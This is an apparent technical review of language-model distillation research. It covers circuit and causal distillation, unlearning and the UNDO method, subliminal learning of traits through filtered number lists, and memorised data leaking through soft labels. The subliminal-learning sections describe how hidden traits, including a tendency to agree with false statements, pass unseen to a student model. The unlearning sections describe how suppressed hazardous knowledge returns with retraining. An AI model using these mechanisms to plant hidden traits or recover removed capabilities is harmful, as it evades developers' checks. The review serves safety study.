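| All weights, teacher's answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| The same, plus CKA on random pairs | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus CKA on whole layers | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| The same, plus CKA on matched heads | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
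| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On entity tracking, circuit distillation closed 10 points of the 13-point gap between the 3B student and its teacher, while full distillation closed 6. On theory of mind, circuit distillation closed 7 points of an 18-point gap, and full distillation closed 5. The gains over training on the teacher's answers alone were statistically significant for both students and both tasks.

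Random pairing left the students worse than no training, so most of the large gap between matched and random pairs is damage from the bad pairs. The layer-level baseline is a fairer test. It updates the same weights but aligns the full attention output of each layer that contains a circuit head with the teacher layer at the same relative depth. Matched heads beat it by three points on entity tracking for both students. For the 3B student on theory of mind, the two-point advantage was not significant (p = 0.19). The 1B student's scores for this baseline also differ by up to two points between the paper's tables.

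Matching the circuit did little by itself. When Wadhwa and colleagues dropped the teacher's answers from the loss and kept only the CKA term, the 3B student scored 0.73 on entity tracking, one point higher than without training, and 0.55 on theory of mind, three points lower than without training.

The paper's appendix also reports results for students given the same fine-tuning as the teacher, without distillation. The 3B model scored 0.83 on entity tracking and 0.66 on theory of mind, slightly better than with circuit distillation. The 1B model scored 0.77 on entity tracking, the same as with circuit distillation, but only 0.58 on theory of mind. Before its arithmetic training, the 8B teacher had scored 0.73 on entity tracking, one point more than the untrained 3B student. So the teacher's extra training created nearly all of the gap that the 3B student closed on entity tracking, and the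 student could have had that training directly. Circuit distillation is more useful when the teacher's training data is unavailable, or when someone wants the ability to be located in known heads.

The evidence is better on the second point. The circuit-distilled 3B student still scored 0.79 on entity tracking with every attention head outside the circuit ablated, compared with 0.71 for the fully distilled student. Training only the circuit heads on the teacher's answers gave 0.75, so about half of the advantage came from restricting which weights could change.

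### Did the teacher's circuit transfer?

The 1B student could have scored higher just by improving the method it already used, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined its internal computation on entity-tracking prompts it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
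| Correlation of causal importance between paired heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Top 20 heads that belong to the student's circuit | 20 | 16 | 18 |

The rise in CKA mostly confirms that training worked, since CKA was part of the loss. The attention result is stronger evidence because the loss doesn't include attention weights. Certain teacher heads attend from the last token to the object in the requested box, and the student heads paired with them do this more after training. But this result covers only three pairs, which the researchers selected because both heads in each pair already ranked among their model's top 20 for this function.

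For the third measure, they patched heads in each model and compared how much this lowered the probability of the right answer. The student heads that matter most now correspond more closely to the teacher heads that matter most. This is good evidence that the student picked up something of how the teacher divides work among its heads. The last row doesn't add to this evidence, since the untrained student already had all 20. They didn't repeat these tests on the 3B student or on theory of mind.

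### Is similar ablation impact evidence of similar function?

Similar ablation impact is weak evidence that two heads do the same job. Ablation impact is a single number, and heads with different jobs can have the same value. If a task takes three steps in a row, removing any one of them may do the same damage. In GPT-2's number circuit, for example, ablating the number-detecting head does almost the same damage as ablating the successor head.

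The published formula has a further problem. It measures both impacts from the student's baseline:

student head's impact = student's score − student's score without the head

teacher head's impact = student's score − teacher's score without the head

Subtracting these to compare them cancels the student's baseline and leaves the gap between the teacher's score without its head and the student's score without its own. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models at the same score, even if the two scores fall by very different amounts. Suppose the teacher scores 0.85 and the student 0.72. If removing a student head lowers the student's score by 5 points, the rule pairs it with a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's score by 18. If removing the student head changes nothing, its match is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's score by 13. If no single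 teacher head makes that much difference, every student head is paired with the same one, the head whose removal lowers the teacher's score most. Wadhwa and colleagues call their pairing heuristic, and these consequences hold only if their code follows the formula.

The measurements before training also suggest that the pairing found few natural counterparts. The average CKA of paired heads was 0.37, barely above the 0.30 to 0.35 for heads that were not partners. The correlation of 0.18 in causal importance could easily be chance with only 34 pairs. So training created most of the similarity between paired heads. This makes it hard to explain why random pairing did harm, since the chosen pairs didn't start out much more alike than random ones.

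*KDFP* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving attention heads out of its distillation, because heads in a student with its own pretraining specialise independently and may not have a meaningful match in the teacher.

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) supervised the student's attention heads without pairing them with individual teacher heads. The task was to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, and the teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. For each kind of decision, Saha Roy found the 40 heads with the largest causal effect in each model and pooled their attention over stretches of text. The student was then trained on the teacher's written reasoning and with a loss that encouraged its pooled attention to fall on the same text as the teacher's at the moment of decision.

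To test the result, Saha Roy identified the trained student's own 40 most important heads and copied their outputs into a run on another patient's summary. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, these heads restored 42% of the original choice between similar codes before training, 48% after training on the teacher's reasoning alone, and 77% with the attention loss. The attention loss thus concentrated more of the decision in a few heads, but coding accuracy didn't detectably change. The F1 score, which combines missed and wrong codes, was very low both with the attention loss (0.046) and without it (0.055).

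The gain in this experiment depended heavily on the choice of teacher heads. It disappeared when Saha Roy built the attention target from unselected heads in the same layers. The choice of student heads mattered less. Supervising the 40 heads that most opposed the right choice worked at least as well as supervising the 40 that most supported it, and after training almost none of those supervised heads were among the student's most important ones. If this holds more generally, finding the right circuit in the teacher matters more than finding its exact counterpart in the student. But the method did not beat ordinary distillation in smaller trials on question answering and programming, where supervising random heads did better.

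### Training on swapped activations

Similar activations can still have different effects on the output. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed training the student on those effects. They objected that matching hidden states pushes a student to copy everything in those states, including what plays no part in the teacher's answer.

Their method is activation patching turned into a training signal. In their illustration, both models fill in the blank in "I ate some ___." A second sentence, "The water ___ solid.", serves as the source. One swap goes like this:

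1. Run the teacher on the second sentence and save its activations at the second word, "water", in two middle layers.
2. Run the teacher on the first sentence, but put the saved activations in the place of those for its second word, "ate". In the illustration, it now predicts "pizza".
3. Do the same in the student, using its own activations from the corresponding layer. It predicts "salad".
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities after the swap move closer to the teacher's after the swap.

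Neither hybrid sentence has a correct answer, but training doesn't need one, because the teacher's response shows what those activations contribute to its output. Suppose the teacher still keeps the verb's meaning at the verb's position in these layers, while the student has already moved it to the blank. The two models might agree perfectly on both original sentences, so output distillation would not detect the difference. The swap would change the teacher's answer but barely affect the student's, and the loss would penalise that mismatch. If the teacher's activations have no effect on its answer, the loss only requires that swapping the student's has no effect either.

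The teacher was the 12-layer BERT-base. The students had six or three layers and started with weights copied from the teacher. Wu, Geiger and colleagues added the swap loss to DistilBERT's three losses and trained on WikiText-103, about 3% of the text used for the original DistilBERT. For each update, they picked one student layer at random and swapped about 30% of the token positions.

| Student | Perplexity without swaps | Perplexity with swaps | GLUE without swaps | GLUE with swaps |
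|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | 15.69 | 13.59 | 75.80 | 76.67 |
| Three layers | 29.51 | 24.85 | 67.42 | 69.36 |

A variant that also compared hidden states after the swap raised the six-layer student's GLUE score to 77.14. The student also improved at answering questions about a passage and at recognising names, though all the gains were modest. Each GLUE figure is an average of 15 runs.

This is broader evidence than Wadhwa and colleagues have, but for a different kind of training. The swaps covered whole layers at many positions, and all of the student's weights could change. The paper also reports only task scores, not whether the student responds like the teacher to swaps it wasn't trained on. Limiting the swaps to a single circuit would combine a narrow target with a causal test of whether the student had matched it.

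### What happens to the student's other abilities?

The students in circuit distillation are complete language models with their own pretraining, so their abilities outside the distilled task never depended on the 8B teacher. The loss could transfer an ability that the teacher has and the student lacks only if that ability shows up in the task's answers or the paired heads. The training might still damage abilities the student already had, which remains an open question.

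Freezing the other weights limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. A changed head adds something different to the residual stream on every input, including those unrelated to boxes or beliefs. The 1B student's entity-tracking circuit has heads in 13 of the model's 16 layers. Several heads in these models also share the weights that determine what they can attend to and what they copy, so updating those weights for a circuit head also changes any heads outside the circuit that share them. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend standard distillation for a generally capable small model, with circuit distillation as a possible addition for one ability.

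Narrow training on outputs has side effects. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama into an 8-billion-parameter one, using training text aimed at one of eight abilities at a time, such as mathematics, coding or handling long documents, and then tested all eight. Training for one ability always changed others. As the training budget rose from 20 million to 150 million tokens, the average harm to the other abilities grew and the extra benefit to the target shrank. Circuit distillation changes fewer weights and may do less harm, but nobody has compared the two. Saha Roy's smaller Qwen student provides some limited evidence. The share of its answers in a readable format fell from 98.7% before training to about 89% afterwards, with or without the attention loss, so the attention loss didn't cause the drop.

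Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, did test their student on tasks other than the one they used to choose heads. They ablated each of the 512 heads in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and measured how well the model could still look up a value in a list of made-up pairs. They kept the heads that mattered most for this task and replaced the others with more efficient components that, like linear attention, keep only a fixed-size summary of the text. They then copied over the teacher's MLPs and trained the whole student to match the teacher's internal activity and outputs.

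| Heads kept | Knowledge tasks, share of teacher's score | Retrieval-heavy tasks, share of teacher's score | Looking up a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

Keeping ten heads chosen on one artificial task restored most of the score on a varied group of tasks, including school mathematics and the MMLU exam. This is encouraging for preserving a circuit, but Bick and colleagues didn't train on that circuit alone. Scores on the knowledge tasks held up even with no heads kept, presumably because of the MLPs and the broad distillation. You couldn't tell from those scores that, without any heads, the student had almost entirely lost the ability to look things up.

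The 95% figure is an average, and results varied by task. The student with ten heads did slightly better than its teacher on school mathematics but scored 54.2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against the teacher's 60.1. Keeping all 512 heads raised the LAMBADA score only to 56.0, so most of the loss there came from the distillation rather than the choice of heads.

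## Do capabilities the teacher holds but does not show reach the student?

A model can have an ability that its outputs no longer show. Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to train a language model to stop using a skill or a body of knowledge. A few steps of further training often bring the skill back, so most of what it requires must still be in the weights. If a developer distils such a model, the student trains only on the suppressed behaviour. By the gradient argument, a student with random starting weights should not acquire the skill unless the skill affects the teacher's outputs on the distillation set.

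Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether a student picks up capabilities that its teacher holds but does not show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation does not pass hidden skills on to the student. Cloud and colleagues (2025), however, found that students picked up a teacher's traits from outputs that seemed unrelated to those traits.

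### Hiding a skill

Lee and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had learned. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model with a scaled-down Gemma 2 architecture on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and Korean was the skill to hide. In a second setting, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic, and the skill to hide was multiplication and division. For each setting they also trained an "oracle", a model of the same size that was never trained on that skill.

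The experiments used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on Korean text while keeping its loss on English text low. Entropy maximisation trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean. RMU pushes the activations in chosen layers towards a random direction on Korean text and holds them near their original values on English text.

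Entropy maximisation suppressed Korean in only 100 training steps, and multiplication and division in ten. The perplexities below are calculated from the published losses.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| English, perplexity | 139 | 147 |
| Korean, perplexity | 32 | 238,000 |
| Addition and subtraction, accuracy | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Multiplication and division, accuracy | 86.8% | 1.3% |

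To find out whether a skill was gone or only hidden, Lee and colleagues retrained each model on the forgotten material and measured how fast the skill returned. The Korean test ran for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the original model had seen. They repeated it at ten learning rates and kept the best result at each point, as someone trying to recover the skill would. All the models that had only gone through unlearning relearned quickly.

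### Two students with the same outputs

In the most informative experiment, Lee and colleagues used the oracle as the teacher and trained two students to match its output probabilities on English and Korean text. One student was the model that already knew Korean, and the other had the same architecture but random starting weights. The KL divergence from the oracle fell to nearly zero for both, so the two students' outputs were nearly the same, even on Korean.

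In the relearning test, the student that had started with Korean in its weights recovered it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The arithmetic models gave the same result. Both students and the teacher were the same size, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. The teacher never had any Korean, so the first student's ability came from its own starting weights, and training it to match the teacher's outputs did not remove it.

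Lee and colleagues then used the unlearned models as teachers for students with random starting weights. These students relearned the hidden skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and some came close to the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and had fallen to 62% on addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this poor trade-off. The student may also have learned from what the teacher still showed of the skill.

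Relearning speed is an indirect measure, because weights that give a model no head start may still contain something useful. Korean and English are also easy to tell apart, and a skill more entangled with what the teacher keeps may be harder to keep out of the student.

Many real students, including DistilGPT-2 and the Ministral models, start with weights from a larger model instead of random ones. If a developer applied unlearning to a model, pruned it and then distilled it, the student could inherit the hidden skill along with the layers it keeps. Lee and colleagues tested students that kept part of the teacher's weights, but they did not test pruned students.

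### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as pretraining. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues damaged a copy of the unlearned model and used distillation to repair it. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself. With α = β = 1 it is a new random network. After the damage, the student trains on the unlearned model's output probabilities until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the skills to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

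With larger values of α, the skill was slower to return, but the repair took more training. The relationship was roughly linear for Korean, while for arithmetic the benefit appeared only from about α = 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% as much data as pretraining for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

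The results on a real model were more modest. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WMDP, a set of questions about biology and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration they tried, but the model's MMLU score fell by about five points, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between the two. Heavier damage was not practical:

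| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Guessing would score 0.25. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. For these runs they also set β to zero, so the damage only multiplied every weight by 1 − α. With α = 0.25, the student began as a copy of the unlearned model with every weight shrunk by a quarter. Because the student inherited so much from that model, the WMDP results are little evidence about a student trained from scratch.

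### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Cloud and colleagues called their finding subliminal learning and published it as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they told the teacher in a prompt that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to favour owls too. The trait transferred mainly when teacher and student started as the same model.

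The effect is easier to study in a smaller experiment, which Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and has two hidden layers of 256 units. Its 13 outputs are ten logits for the digits and three auxiliary logits that don't represent anything.

1. Create one set of random weights and give it to both teacher and student.
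2. Train the teacher to recognise digits, using only the ten digit logits in the loss.
3. Show both networks images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities over the three auxiliary logits.
4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit logits.

For each noise image, the student received only three probabilities, which contain two independent numbers because they sum to one. Its training data included no digits, labels or digit logits from the teacher. Its accuracy on real digits still averaged 55%, against 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

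This happens because the hidden layers feed both the digit logits and the auxiliary logits. When the teacher learns digits, its hidden layers change, which shifts its auxiliary logits even on noise. To match them, the student has to change its own hidden layers. Its digit logits never enter its loss, so the weights from its hidden layers to those logits stay at their starting values. The teacher's hidden layers were trained with output weights that started at the same values, so similar hidden layers also work in the student.

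Suppose the whole network has one adjustable weight w, with a digit score of 2w and an auxiliary score of 3w. The teacher and student both start at w = 1. Learning digits moves the teacher to w = 1.5, which raises its auxiliary score from 3 to 4.5. A student that matches the 4.5 also ends at w = 1.5 and gets the teacher's digit score of 3. A student with a different random start might have an auxiliary score of −3w instead. It can match 4.5 only with w = −1.5, which makes its digit score −3, so it gets the digit wrong despite matching the auxiliary score exactly.

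### The argument for one step

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single training step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the teacher's loss on digits. The teacher takes one small gradient step, which changes its weights by

Δ = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

Let J be the table of derivatives of the auxiliary logits with respect to the weights, at θ₀ and on the noise images. For a small step, the teacher's auxiliary logits change by about JΔ. The student is still at θ₀, so this change is also the gap it has to close. If it minimises the squared gap, its first step is

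δ = η JᵀJΔ

The effect of that step on the student's own digit loss is approximately

∇L(θ₀) · δ = −(η/ε) ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student's digit loss either falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if JΔ = 0, meaning that, to first order, the teacher's training did not change its auxiliary logits on these images. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a version for training on probabilities, which adds a matrix between Jᵀ and J but reaches the same conclusion.

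The argument assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights and that the training steps are small. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to digits, and its derivatives differ too, so the product no longer has to be negative. We also can't predict from this argument how much the student will learn.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a similar calculation to find what makes the effect larger. A student that matches three auxiliary outputs can receive information about at most three directions of the last hidden layer for each image, so adding auxiliary outputs increases transfer. Random noise also works better than structured images, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating all parts of the hidden layers. Their experiments confirmed both predictions, and transfer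 occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

### Does the effect last for a whole training run?

A teacher trains for many steps, so its weights may end up far from where they started. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as a local result for this reason. A larger change in the teacher makes the signal clearer at first, but once the change is too large, the student can match the teacher's outputs through weight changes unrelated to the hidden trait.

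Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients at each of the student's training steps, one for matching the auxiliary logits and one for classifying real digits. The two pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, but they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. This slight alignment had a large cumulative effect over the roughly 300 steps of a run.

They then subtracted the component of the matching gradient that lay along the digit gradient whenever it would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy dropped from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment between the gradients causes the transfer. However, the intervention was somewhat harsher than a neutral removal because it kept the steps on which matching made digit recognition worse.

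Liminal training, a milder countermeasure, was much less effective. It keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, then gradually relaxes this constraint. It had suppressed trait transfer in small language models, but here it lowered accuracy only to 49%. The student learned digits later and caught up as the constraint weakened.

### When does a language model pick up a trait?

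The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait inside Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's residual stream. This gave them a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student's residual stream had shifted in a similar direction. Adding this shift to the original model produced the preference without any training. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

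The teacher's outputs can pass one of its internal directions to the student if the two models use the same coordinates. The student learned the direction even when Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with a random vector. For a recognisable trait to transfer, the vector also had to produce that trait when added to the model. For four animals, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn to prefer those animals.

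This also suggests why transfer between different models usually fails. A steering vector from Qwen helped predict number lists that a Qwen teacher had written, but the corresponding vector in OLMo, a model from another family, worsened OLMo's predictions of the same lists.

Even with a shared start, small changes to the training can stop the transfer. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

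W = W₀ + sBA

Here s is a scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in B, and it limits how complex the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high and disappeared when they trained all the weights. For Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles transferred best at rank 64.

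The system prompt also mattered. Without this training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Much of the effect depended on the early MLP layers at the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

The outcome can also depend on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not install the steering vector, because a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the weak but consistent signal. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's updates, which lets the signal accumulate. Like Nief and colleagues, they saw the number-list effect only with low-rank training, so it is less likely to matter when someone distils a model by updating all its weights. However, the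 digit experiment does update all the weights, so low-rank training is not always required.

The data may contain a clear trace of the trait even when the student doesn't learn it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's prompt from its number lists. The method also worked on lists that had hardly changed the behaviour of Llama 3 students fine-tuned on them.

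The strength of the signal depends on the weights that teacher and student share. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the noisier model as both teacher and student, made transfer stronger. This supports the idea that the trait travels through accidental connections in the weights, which both models have only because they started as the same network.

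### The student may learn a neighbouring trait

A test that checks only for the teacher's exact trait can miss a transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 cities, animals or colours, and measured how the student's log-probability changed for all 30. Teacher and student started from the same open model, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. In 56%, an answer from the same group gained more, such as another colour of similar hue.

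In one experiment, the teacher preferred vermilion. The student's preferences for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion rose together early in training, but by the end its log-probability for "red" had risen by 10.89 and for "vermilion" by only 0.16. Zhao and Zhong also found structured transfer in Llama 3.1, while Nief and colleagues found none in that model when they counted its answers. Such differences in measurement may partly explain the disagreement about how often subliminal learning occurs.

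Madl found an exception to the need for shared starting weights. In pretrained language models, a preference for a single token could pass to a student that started from different weights than the teacher. The preference passes through the output matrix, which has one row per token, with similar rows for related tokens. A teacher that favours one name also gives slightly more probability to tokens with similar rows. Even when Madl removed the name from the student's loss, the student's probability for it rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. Making the name's row perpendicular to those similar rows stopped the transfer, but equally large random edits did not.

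Independently trained language models develop similar relations between their tokens, so this signal means much the same to each of them. Not every trait transfers this way. Madl also excluded the words that mark agreement and correction from a student's loss, and the student still picked up about 63% of its teacher's tendency to agree with false statements. This tendency depended mainly on the layers before the output matrix.

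### Memorised examples in soft labels

A student can also learn from a teacher's probabilities facts that the teacher memorised about inputs the student never sees. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 classes assigned at random. No rule linked the sequences to their classes, so the teacher had to memorise them. They then trained students, also pretrained GPT-2 models, on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested the students on the rest.

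| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. The paper's simplest case, logistic regression with two classes, shows how this is possible. The teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so each logit the student is trained on gives one linear equation for the teacher's weights. With 1,600 weights and 1,600 independent equations, the student can recover every weight and reproduce every label the teacher memorised. The student's starting weights don't matter because the equations have only one solution.

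For this to work, the student needs detailed probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová used a high temperature of 20 for GPT-2. In another experiment, they set the smallest probabilities to zero, and students did worse on the held-out examples. Storing only the top few probabilities may therefore reduce this kind of leak.

Temperature also mattered when a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The researchers stopped training some teachers after they had memorised their training sums but before they had learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough of those sums answered the rest of them correctly, but did no better than the teacher on sums it had not memorised. At 0.1, students picked up almost nothing specific to the teacher and could sometimes learn the rule that it had not.

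### Reconciling the results

The traits in subliminal learning are absent from the distillation set, but the teacher shows them on other inputs. The owl-loving teacher names the owl when asked for its favourite animal, and the digit teacher recognises images of digits. The memorised classes also appear in the teacher's ordinary behaviour on other inputs. Lee and colleagues' teachers, however, had stopped showing the skill even on Korean text. A student could match such a teacher's outputs on every input and still not know Korean. The skill survives in the teacher's weights, which let it relearn Korean faster.

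In all these experiments, what the student learns depends on whether the outputs it trains on contain a trace of the trait and whether its starting weights let it respond to that trace.

| Experiment | Trace in the outputs | Student's starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle teaches a model that knows Korean | None | Already contain Korean | Relearns Korean quickly |
| Unlearned model teaches a new student | Faint, if any | Random | Relearns much more slowly than its teacher |
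| Auxiliary logits, shared start | Yes | Same as the teacher's | 55% accuracy on digits |
| Auxiliary logits, separate start | Yes | Unrelated to the teacher's | No useful transfer |
| Number lists from a prompted teacher | Yes | Same pretrained model | Depends on trait, rank, prompt and optimiser |
| Memorised examples, GPT-2 | Yes, in the full probabilities | Same pretrained model | Up to 65% on unseen examples |

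The one-step formula contains both conditions. The trace is JΔ, the change that the teacher's training makes to the outputs in use. The step JᵀJΔ converts that trace back into a weight change, which is only guaranteed to be right if J describes both networks. A shared start matters less when the outputs determine the teacher's whole function, as in logistic regression, or when the trace affects different models in the same way, as with Madl's tokens.

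UNDO falls between these cases. Its student keeps part of the unlearned model's weights, so a skill that returns quickly could come from what those weights still contain. Distillation could also restore some of the skill, because the student and teacher remain partly aligned. The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. To test the second, one could hide a skill such as Korean in a teacher, then distil the teacher into a new student that starts from the random weights the teacher had before pretraining. Those weights contain no Korean, so if this student relearned Korean faster than one with different random weights, the head start must have come through the teacher's outputs.

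## Why does the training signal say so little about rare behaviour?

The distillation loss is an average over every token in the distillation set, so a behaviour counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose the teacher has a behaviour that matters on one token in 100,000. On that token the teacher is almost certain of the right continuation, and the student gives it a probability of only 0.7%. The KL divergence there is about 5 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), which is a very large error. Its contribution to the average is

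5 / 100,000 = 0.00005

Suppose the student's average loss is 0.1 nats per token, and its failure on a rare behaviour contributes 0.00005 nats of that, or 0.05%. The student could offset this failure by improving its predictions on all the other tokens by 0.00005 nats each, and nobody watching the loss would notice.

A large error also changes the weights less than its size suggests. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for each logit is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's, which can't exceed 1 in size. On a token the teacher is sure of, an error of 5 nats gives a gradient of about 0.99 in size, only ten times the 0.10 from an error of 0.1 nats, even though the error is 50 times larger.

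The student may still learn the behaviour. A run of 10 billion tokens would contain about 100,000 examples of it, and the optimiser could keep reducing the error if nothing else needed the same weights. But a student with too little capacity has to give something up, and giving up rare behaviour increases the loss least. A small distillation set also makes the behaviour harder to learn, since a million tokens would contain only about ten examples.

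In this example the input is rare, but other behaviours are rare answers to common inputs. A teacher might reply to an ordinary question by asking what the user meant, but only once in 1,000 times. Every such question then provides some evidence of the behaviour, because the teacher assigns a probability of about 0.001 to the opening of that reply. A trainer can collect more examples of rare inputs, but the student will keep rare answers only if the training signal preserves small probabilities.

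### Keeping only the top probabilities

Storing all of a teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, according to Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. The obvious economy is to keep the K most probable tokens at each position and treat the rest as zero. If P is the teacher's total probability on the tokens it keeps, the gradient for each of the student's logits changes from qᵢ − pᵢ to

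P qᵢ − pᵢ for a token in the top K

P qᵢ for any other token

The gradient for a discarded token is always positive, so every update pushes its logit down. For a token in the top K, the gradient reaches zero only when qᵢ = pᵢ/P, which is higher than the teacher's probability pᵢ. The student therefore learns to be overconfident about common answers and to rule out rare ones.

Anshumann and colleagues propose drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution instead, and storing how often each one came up. Here are both methods on a vocabulary of four tokens:

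| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Top two, as the student learns them | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| One possible set of ten draws | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average over many sets of draws | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Any single set of draws is inaccurate. About two thirds of sets leave out D, which makes its share too low, and the rest give it a share of at least 0.10, which is too high. These errors balance out on average, so the estimate is unbiased. The gradient is the student's probability minus the target, so it is also right on average.

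We can also draw tokens from another distribution r if we weight each draw of token i by pᵢ/rᵢ. If r gives each of the four tokens above a probability of 0.25, each draw of D has a weight of 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, and D's average is again 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. The estimates can still be noisy, though. When Anshumann and colleagues drew uniformly from a full vocabulary, training diverged.

They tested the methods by training a student of 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, with a teacher of 3 billion.

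| Teacher probabilities stored per position | Loss on text | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None, trained on text alone | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12, drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

(In another table in the paper, the student trained without a teacher has a calibration error of 0.4%.) The student trained on the teacher's top 12 probabilities did worse than the one trained without a teacher. The direction of the gradient explains much of this. The top-12 gradient was 58° away from the gradient computed with all the probabilities, while the random-draw gradient was only 4° away. Training from stored random draws was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as running the teacher alongside the student, and about 10% slower than training without a teacher.

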